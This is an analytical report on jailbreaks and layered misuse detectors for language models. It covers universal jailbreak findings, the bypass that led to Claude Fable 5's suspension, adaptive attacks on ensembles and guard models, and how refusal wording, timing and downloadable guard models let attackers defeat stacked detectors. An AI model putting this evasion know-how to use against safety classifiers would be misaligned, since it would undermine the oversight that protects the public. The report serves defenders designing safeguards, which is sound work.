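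- **Universal across models:** one technique works on protected models from different developers. An attacker could then perfect it on a freely available model before trying it on the company's service.

A technique can be universal in one of these senses but not the others, though the history of the term has encouraged people to confuse them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported an automated attack that worked across many harmful requests and, with varying success, on several companies' models. That attack was universal in two senses, but later findings often concern only one.

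UK AISI uses "universal jailbreak" for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". By December 2025 it had found at least one for each system whose safeguards it had tested, but it did not report that any single jailbreak worked on all of them.

The institute's best-known comparison suggests that attacks on one system don't always work on another. The institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, presumably because the public one wasn't enough. The institute credits such progress partly to extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, although comparing two systems can't show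 how much each layer contributed.

The same model also took far longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm. UK AISI explains that some monitoring models cover only one category, which leaves others much more exposed. Dividing the work among narrow detectors can create such gaps. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness.

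*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, provides the strongest recent evidence against a jailbreak that works everywhere. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automatically assembled attacks against four leading models. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

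xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, and FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two. For Grok, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. None of the hundreds of jailbreaks was therefore universal across all four models. FAR.AI warns that it tested only some of the attacks that exist and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

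OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5 per cent for a later model, Astra. Yet FAR.AI's attacks didn't produce a universal jailbreak against Sol as OpenAI serves it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards around the model, including classifiers that read its activations and a check on certain conversations that can block unsafe answers. These layers probably stopped many requests that the model would have answered. OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks, so their results can't be combined to show how often the model and the other layers miss the same attack.

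None of these tests measured whether a single technique works across different detectors. But any harmful answer from a layered system has passed every layer that could have stopped it. A universal jailbreak for such a system must therefore defeat all of its detectors on many requests, though it may not work against other systems' detectors.

The table classifies these findings, along with two results from earlier tests of separate detectors.

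| Finding | Across requests | Across detectors | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Not measured separately | Yes, with varying success |
| UK AISI, every system tested | Yes | Only those within each system | Not reported |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, within a domain | Only those within each system | Not across all four |
| Waibl and colleagues, one way of disguising text | Tested on many harmful prompts | Largely: 17 of 19 detectors caught less than half | Not tested |
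| Young, 291 prompts misclassified by at least seven of ten guard models | No, these were separate prompts | Largely | Not tested |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a company that plans to buy a second guard model. Waibl and colleagues showed that one way of disguising text can weaken detectors from many developers. But most of the 19 detectors still caught some of the disguised attacks, and the result doesn't measure how often two detectors missed the same attack.

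### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a bypass of Anthropic's safeguards led the US government to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations.

To make Fable 5 safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers that detect misuse in three areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

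An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But according to SC Media, UK AISI testers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days had extended it to multi-step tasks. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek also reported a public claim, made soon after the launch, that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim. The bypass that led to the suspension was a different one.

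Researchers at Amazon found that bypass, a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon and didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

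The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had been minor. It had found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on bug bounties, also considered it minor.

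Anthropic's explanation depends on what it calls a safety margin: it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to slip through. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got into this margin and obtained only routine defensive work. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. If this account is right, the bypass gave users little beyond what Opus 4.8 could have given them after a block. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back on sale.

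Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

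The published accounts don't show that the bypass was universal in any of the three senses. It produced a single piece of exploit code and help with finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic uses "universal" only for a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. There is no report that the bypass got past the biology classifiers or worked in every area of cybersecurity.

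It is harder to judge whether the technique was universal across detectors, even within Fable 5. The request got past the classifiers, and the model then answered. But the model may never have been trained to refuse routine defensive work, which other models performed without any bypass. If so, the classifiers were the only layer that could have stopped the request in real time, and the technique didn't have to defeat several layers. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its classifiers checked the request or what they have in common, and no one has reported trying the technique on another company's detectors.

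Eight other models wrote the same exploit code, but this doesn't show that the Amazon technique would get past safeguards against writing it. Anthropic had said in its statement of 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass, so the result shows only that those models had the ability and weren't blocked from using it.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on a shared way of rating jailbreaks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they also want a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's proposed scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It combines breadth (the number of different offensive tasks for which a technique works), how much capability the attacker gains, how easily the technique can be turned into an attack,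 and how easily others can discover it. Breadth corresponds to universality across requests. None of the four criteria covers whether the technique works on other detectors or models, so the company couldn't tell from a high score whether its own guard model was vulnerable.

In the Fable 5 case, one narrow bypass in a single category shut down the whole service for more than two weeks, even for people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. Splitting the work among a larger number of narrow detectors wouldn't have reduced that loss and might have given attackers more chances to cause it. Few companies, though, run a model that a government would treat as a national security concern.

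## Whether combining detectors stops an attacker who adapts

If a company blocks every input that any of its detectors flags, adding a detector can shrink the set of inputs that get through but can't enlarge it. Very few inputs should fool both a guard model and a probe if the inputs that fool one are unlike those that fool the other.

This argument is about how many inputs get past the detectors, but an attacker needs only one that does. An adaptive attacker knows which defences are in place and searches for an input that gets past all of them, so an extra detector helps only if it makes that search much longer. Researchers have mostly tested this on image classifiers, where they can automate the search and measure the result precisely. More recently, they have begun to test detectors for language models in the same way.

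### Three combined defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues at Berkeley (2017) asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They studied small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. They measured an attacker's effort by distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value between 0 and 1. If a defence works, the attacker should have to change the picture so much that people notice.

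They attacked three combinations, knowing exactly how each one worked:

- **Feature squeezing** makes simplified copies of a picture, one with fewer shades and one with smoothed detail, and raises an alarm if the classifier's predictions for the copies and the original differ too much.
- **Specialists and a generalist** are classifiers trained on different subsets of the possible labels. The system treats low agreement among them as a sign of an attack.
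- **Three separate detectors**, which different teams had designed without each other in mind, work under an any-block rule.

The attacks succeeded on every picture tested. The table gives the average distortion they needed.

| Combination | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
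| Specialists and a generalist | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | No figure | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | No figure | 0.18 |

On handwritten digits, beating the full feature squeezing defence took 23 per cent more distortion than beating its stronger part alone. On photographs it took less. That would be impossible if the attacks were perfect and the defence blocked everything that any one part blocked, because an input that passed every part would also pass the strongest. But feature squeezing checks whether predictions agree, which is different from requiring an attack to survive each simplification of the input. The search may also have missed smaller distortions that would beat the stronger part alone.

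The three separate detectors most closely resemble a company's overlapping detectors. Together they raised the distortion an attacker needed by about 60 per cent, but a distortion of 0.18, spread evenly over a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, changes each colour value by only about a third of 1 per cent, which nobody would see. He and colleagues say that the combination was only slightly harder to fool than its strongest member, though they give figures for that comparison only for feature squeezing.

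They then attacked each of the three detectors separately and checked how often the same picture also fooled the others:

| Attack made against | Fooled the separate classifier | Fooled the probe on inner layers | Fooled the check on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Probe on inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Check on the last layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

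The check on the last layer added very little, since it missed at least 92 per cent of the attacks made against either the classifier or the probe. The classifier and the probe each caught about half of the attacks made against the other, so together they would have given real protection from someone who knew about only one of them. But an attacker who targeted all three detectors together still succeeded every time. A company that tests how well attacks on one detector work against the others therefore measures its protection only against attackers who don't target them all.

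### How a weak test makes a combination look strong

Combined defences kept appearing after 2017, with better reported results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and got round all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Three were ensembles, groups of models that decide together.

In one ensemble, each model answered a different yes-or-no question about the picture, and the pattern of answers determined the label. Its developers reported that it still classified 57 per cent of attacked pictures correctly when no pixel value could change by more than 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to below 5 per cent. Another ensemble took a majority vote among three models that stored their numbers at different levels of precision, and they reduced its accuracy to 1.5 per cent.

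The remaining ensemble used a training method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), and its case shows most clearly what had gone wrong. Its reported accuracy under attack was 48 per cent when pixel values could change by up to 0.01. The attacks in the original test improved each picture in only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues used the developers' own trained models and simply made the test more thorough:

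| Change to the test, each added to those above | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original test, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The ensemble was the same in every row. Nearly half of its apparent protection disappeared when the testers changed one setting. Someone who stopped testing at that point might have concluded that the ensemble was moderately strong.

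Ensembles are particularly easy to test badly. An automated attack works by finding which small changes to the input will help, and combining several models can obscure that information without making the models any harder to fool. In the ensemble of yes-or-no questions, the calculation that merged the answers was numerically unstable, so standard attacks chose their changes poorly. The published results contained a warning sign, because the ensemble still scored nearly 40 per cent when pixel values could change by 0.5. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do that well on ten kinds of object if all the pictures are identical. The attack must therefore have failed for some reason other than the ensemble's robustness.

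Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that these defences worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Buyers should read suppliers' figures with the same caution. If a product's reported attack success rate is close to zero, they should ask how many times the testers tried each request, whether the testers knew which detectors they faced, and whether successes were still increasing when testing stopped.

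### Training models to have different weaknesses

The ensemble in the last table was designed to have diverse members. Developers who train an ensemble's members together can penalise them for being alike, which a company that buys two finished guard models can't do. If any combination of detectors could resist an adaptive attacker, one trained this way should be among the best candidates.

Four methods have received much of the attention:

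- **ADP**, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), rewards members for agreeing on the right label while differing over how likely the wrong ones are.
- **GAL** penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions.
- **DVERGE** makes attacks against each member and trains the other members to resist them.
- **TRS**, whose theory of transfer appeared earlier, penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness.

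*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains why ADP was hoped to help. Attackers without access to a defence often develop their attacks on a substitute model, and if attacks don't transfer well between models, those attacks should rarely work against the real system.

The methods' developers reported large gains. *DVERGE* (2020) reported that an ensemble of eight models trained by its method still classified 26 per cent of pictures correctly at a maximum change of 0.02, compared with 9 per cent for GAL and 5 per cent for ADP. *TRS* reported 50.5 per cent accuracy against a standard attack at 0.01, compared with 37 per cent for DVERGE. Penalising similar gradients without also requiring smoothness gave 0 per cent in the same test, so reducing gradient similarity alone did not protect the ensemble there.

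Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, re-tested all four with an attack designed for ensembles, which concentrates on whichever members matter most to the joint decision. These are the results for ensembles of eight models at a maximum change of 0.01:

| Method | Correct under attack, earlier figure | Correct under attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 56.3% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 59.6% | 55.6% |
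| TRS | 23.6% | 15.6% |

DVERGE kept nearly all of its reported advantage at this level, and GAL kept about half. But at 0.02, most of the ensembles Yu and colleagues examined were at or near 0 per cent.

The result for TRS is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues couldn't get the original models and trained their own with the published code. Their versions scored only 14 to 18 per cent against the same standard type of attack for which *TRS* reported 50.5 per cent. Most of the gap therefore existed before Yu and colleagues used their stronger attack, and it may reflect differences in training. Their versions also classified only about 70 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with about 92 per cent for the other ensembles.

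Diversity helped so little partly because the individual members were weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that, in the ensembles it examined, which were trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS, no member could resist an attack aimed directly at it. Training had taught the members to resist attacks made for one another, which helps against attackers who have to practise on a substitute. When the attacks in *TRS* came from other models, its ensemble still classified more than 25 per cent of photographs correctly at a change of 0.06, while every rival was below 6 per cent. This protection matters less if attackers can study the real ensemble, because they can then attack it directly.

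Making each member stronger had a larger effect. Yu and colleagues also tested DVERGE models trained on attacks against themselves as well as one another. With three members, the ensemble still classified 43 per cent of pictures correctly at a change of 0.03, three times the change in the table. Accuracy fell slightly with more members, to 41 per cent with five and 39 per cent with eight. The extra training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, to between 84 and 87 per cent.

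Developers have also tried to diversify ensembles by altering the input differently for each model, for example by rotating or blurring it. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested such a defence with adaptive attacks and concluded that it didn't provide the expected protection.

### Where combinations have helped

Combining detectors can force an attacker to change more of the input, even if it can't stop the attack. Suppose a spam filter adds up points for suspicious words and blocks any message that scores 5 or more. One filter gives 5 points to a single word and ignores the rest, so a spammer only has to replace that word. Another averages several filters, each trained on different words, and gives 1 point to each of ten words. A message that contains all ten scores 10, so the spammer has to replace six of them to get below 5, which may make the message useless as an advertisement.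 The averaged filter is harder to evade because it relies on more words, and a company could get the same benefit from one well-trained filter that spread its points evenly.

Tests on security data give this argument some support, though the benefit of an ensemble depended heavily on the attack. *CARE* (2024) compared single models with ensembles on four security datasets. One attack defeated a single decision tree every time but succeeded only 51 per cent of the time against an ensemble of trees. Two other attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against every ensemble but one, and adaptive attacks did even better.

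How well an ensemble resists attack also depends on how it combines its members' answers. Most of the image ensembles averaged their members' predictions, and Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of the eight members was often enough to fool the whole ensemble. Blocking an input when any detector flags it is stricter, so the poor results for averaged ensembles may understate how well overlapping detectors can work. However, the three separate detectors that He and colleagues attacked used this stricter rule and also failed.

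Text also differs from pictures in ways that could help the defender. Changes to words can't be invisibly small, and a reworded request has to keep enough of its meaning for the protected model to give a useful answer. But an attack on a chatbot doesn't have to look like an ordinary message, so the attacker can rewrite the whole text, with no equivalent of the limit on distortion in pictures.

### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

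The clearest evidence about language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Four of the twelve were detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. Against the fourth, PIGuard, they succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

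This is consistent with the BELLS-O benchmark, where PIGuard caught 92 per cent of prompt injections. Each injection in the benchmark had one chance to get past the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker can keep trying until something works. If 7.9 per cent of injections get through, an attacker who sent 15 unrelated ones would have a 71 per cent chance of getting at least one past the detector, even without learning anything from the failures. PIGuard is still a good choice for catching injections copied from the internet, but its benchmark score doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to get past it.

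People were better attackers than the automated methods. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced. On a subset of tasks that allowed a direct comparison, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A company that tests its detectors only with automated attacks will therefore probably overestimate how well they work.

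Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. However, they tested the twelve defences separately and give no success rate for combinations, so their evidence is weaker for combined detectors than for single ones. They gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

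How much work an attack takes matters a great deal to a company, since few services need to withstand every attacker forever. If a second detector turns an afternoon's work into a month's, many attackers will give up or choose another target, and the company will have more time to notice the ones who persist.

### How many tries an attacker needs

Suppose a company runs three overlapping detectors, and each lets through one in 100 attempts. How much work an attacker must do depends on what the service reveals when it blocks a request.

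If the service reveals which detector flagged a request, the attacker can learn to evade them one at a time. Each takes about 100 tries on average, so all three take about 300. This assumes that the request still evades one detector after the attacker changes it to evade the next, which won't always be true.

If the service reveals only that it blocked the request, the attacker has to get past all three in the same try. When the detectors fail independently, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the attacker needs about a million tries on average. In general, if there are *n* detectors and each lets through a share *p* of tries, the two averages are:

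tries needed when refusals identify the detector = *n*/*p*

tries needed when they don't, with independent detectors = 1/*p*ⁿ

At 200 tries a day, an attacker would need a day and a half to make 300 tries and nearly 14 years to make a million. A fourth detector would add only 100 tries if refusals identify which detector caught the attack, but would multiply the number of tries by 100 if they don't.

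Correlation closes most of this gap. Suppose the three detectors share a blind spot, a type of request that all of them miss, and otherwise fail independently. In the table, each detector's own miss rate stays at one in 100, while the number of tries that fall into the blind spot varies.

| Tries that fall into the shared blind spot | Correlation between any two detectors | Average tries with uninformative refusals |
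|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the attacker's work a hundredfold. At 0.1, the attacker needs five days instead of 14 years. At 0.5, random attempts succeed sooner than defeating the detectors one at a time, so it hardly matters whether the attacker can tell which detector caused a refusal. The two language-model judges that Yang tested had a correlation of about 0.43, although their miss rates were higher than one in 100.

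The company could instead spend its money on one general model that let through only one try in 1,000. An attacker would then need about 1,000 tries, whatever the refusals revealed. That is more than three times as many as it takes to beat three ordinary detectors when each refusal identifies the detector that made it, and the same as when refusals don't identify the detector and the correlation is 0.1. Three detectors are the better investment only if they are very nearly independent and the service doesn't help attackers tell them apart.

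Attackers who learn from their failures would probably find a shared blind spot sooner than the table suggests. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pipeline with an input detector and an output detector stopped every seriously harmful request under ordinary attacks. But 71 per cent of such requests succeeded under an attack built for layered defences, when the attacker could tell which layer had refused. An attack developed without access to the pipeline succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

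### What a refusal should reveal

A service should give the same refusal whichever detector triggered it. It should also keep detectors' scores private, because an attacker can use them to tell whether each change helped, even when every try fails. The automated attack that Nasr and colleagues used on detectors received both the score and the verdict. Its success rates therefore apply to an attacker with more information than a careful service would provide, although the people in their competition often succeeded with much less information.

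Even if every refusal has the same wording, its timing can reveal which check blocked the request. If the refusal arrives after half a paragraph has appeared on the screen, the user knows that the request passed the input check. The company can hide this by holding back the answer until all the checks finish, but then everyone waits longer for a reply. It might reasonably hold back answers only on subjects such as weapons, where a successful attack would be most serious.

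Vague refusals also frustrate people who did nothing wrong. An administrator whose script triggers a false alarm wants to know what to change. The company can record which detector flagged the request, give the user a reference number, and let support staff look up the record. It can also publish its rules, since knowing that a service refuses weapons requests doesn't reveal which detector caught a particular one. Developers who build on the service may need more detail, which the company can give them once it has checked their identity.

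None of this works for a detector that attackers can run themselves. Many guard models are free to download, so an attacker can test requests on a private copy as often as they like without the company knowing. If two of the three detectors are public, the attacker can prepare requests that pass both. If the detectors are independent, each prepared request has a one in 100 chance of passing the third, so the attacker needs about 100 tries on the live service instead of a million. A company that uses public guard models should add at least one detector that outsiders can't obtain, such as a classifier trained on its own data or a probe on a model whose weights it keeps private.

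## How to build a system that uses both kinds of detector

A company that runs a guard model alongside narrow detectors needs a rule for what to do when their results conflict, and that rule can matter more than the choice of detectors. If the guard model allows a message but a probe flags it, blocking the message will sometimes stop an attack and sometimes annoy an innocent user.

### What each combining rule costs

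Besides the any-block rule, a company can use a majority vote or a strict cascade, which blocks an input only if a first detector flags it and then a second one does too. The table shows the results of these rules for detectors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks and flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Detectors | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
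|---|---|---|---|
| No combination | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| Any-block | 2 | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Strict cascade | 2 | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any-block | 3 | 0.01% | 2.97% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 0.73% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, a strict cascade blocks a request only when both flag it, while an any-block rule blocks it when either does. The cascade misses nearly twice as many attacks as one detector alone and 39 times as many as the any-block rule. But it blocks one harmless request in 10,000, compared with about one in 50 under the any-block rule.

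A majority vote among three detectors beats a single detector on both counts if all three check for the same threats. A majority vote wouldn't work for the company's five narrow detectors, because only the weapons classifier looks for weapons requests and the other four would always outvote it. When detectors check for different threats, each must be able to block an input by itself.

False alarms add up when any one of the five detectors can block a request. If each blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, and their false alarms are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would turn away about 4,900 of them. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each detector could block only about 0.2 per cent, and raising its threshold that far would make it miss more attacks. Overlapping false alarms would lower the total, but the company would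 have to measure the assembled system to find out by how much.

A weighted score uses each detector's score as well as its verdict. Suppose a probe and a guard model both give higher scores to more suspicious messages, and that an any-block rule needs a threshold of 2 on each to keep false alarms acceptable. A message that scores 1.7 on both gets through. If the company averages the scores instead, the detectors' chance errors partly cancel out. It may then be able to lower the threshold to 1.5 without causing more false alarms, which would block the message.

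When the system averages the two detectors' scores, a very low score from one can cancel a high score from the other. A message that scores 4 on the probe and −2 on the guard model averages 1 and gets through, although a rule that blocks any message flagged by either detector would have stopped it. The company can limit this risk by also blocking any message that scores above, say, 3.5 on either detector.

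### Where a cascade is easiest to bypass

When a low-compute screening detector selects which inputs the guard model checks, engineers can set the screening threshold very low, because a flag triggers a closer check rather than a refusal.

Suppose the screening detector then misses only 1 per cent of attacks but flags 10 per cent of harmless requests. The guard model misses 5 per cent and blocks 1 per cent, as before. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 5.95 per cent of attacks and blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. It catches only slightly fewer attacks than running the guard model on all traffic, with about a tenth of the guard model's computation.

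However, even a perfect guard model would not catch the 1 per cent of attacks that the screening detector misses, and an attacker who finds a reliable way past the screening detector has bypassed the whole cascade. The screening detector is usually the smallest detector in the system and uses the least compute. An attacker can also succeed by getting past the guard model alone, because a strict cascade blocks only what both detectors flag.

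The system can also send the guard model a random sample of the traffic that the screening detector cleared, which adds little compute. With a 2 per cent sample, there is an 87 per cent chance that the guard model checks at least one of 100 attempts that use the same bypass. This won't stop the first attack, but it can reveal that the screening detector has a blind spot.

### Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers

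The main documented case of a system that combines detectors is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then fine-tuned one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model produced them, and either could block the exchange.

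Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block prompts that asked for answers in a form the output classifier couldn't interpret. They deliberately used one detector to cover a weakness in the other, as Littlewood and Miller recommend in their theory of diverse software.

Anthropic then invited outsiders to break a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a technique that got answers to all ten, even counting answers with only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

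A sample of prompts from this exercise shows how much each layer contributed:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude's trained refusals only | 14% |
| With the input classifier | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier let through. If both classifiers were equally good and their misses were independent, about 0.3 per cent of attacks would have succeeded. The actual figure isn't much higher, so the two classifiers probably missed fairly different attacks. Sharma and colleagues didn't report how the output classifier performed by itself, so the correlation can't be calculated.

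An improved version was practical to run. It raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refused a further 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and provided an automated grader that told participants when an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have had less feedback and might have faced an updated classifier.

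### One classifier for the whole exchange, then a probe

Further testing showed that a prompt and its answer could look harmless separately but not together, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to the exchange classifier. Because it needed more compute, they tried two designs that needed less. They count a vulnerability as serious if one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

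| System | Computing cost, relative to the original pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

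In the cascade of two exchange classifiers, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10 per cent of it to a classifier roughly three times its size. The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer classifier and more efficient software. The small classifier used about 77 per cent of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

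Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that screening cost. The probe reads activations from every layer of the protected model while it generates an answer, and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an external classifier, a separate model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

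Suppose, for illustration, that the probe sends the classifier any exchange it scores above 0, and the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35 and the answer continues. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system stops the answer. But if the probe gives −3, the classifier never runs, even though it might have given the exchange a 6, which would have raised the final score to 1.05 and blocked it. An attack can therefore still get through by fooling the probe alone, but the probe checks the exchange repeatedly as the answer grows, so the attack has to keep the probe's score low throughout.

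The final system used about one-fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier needed. Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1 per cent to the model's computing. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

The saving is much better established than the gain in security. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, testers would have found about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none 48 per cent of the time. At the original pair's rate, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The results are consistent with either a large improvement over the cascade or no improvement.

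The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent reduction from the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the original pair refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the single exchange classifier refused less than the final system does. All these rates are low enough for most services. At 0.05 per cent, a service with 100,000 requests a day refuses about 50.

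### Why the case supports both merging and diversity

Anthropic gained from merging detectors because an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, has information that no rule for combining separate input and output classifiers could recover. If the evidence of harm lies in how an answer relates to its prompt, the separate classifiers may both give low scores, and neither a vote nor a weighted average of two low scores will trigger an alarm.

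The final system also benefited from using different kinds of detector. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different detectors gave to about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, in which people had tried to get harmful answers. The larger external classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller external classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier.

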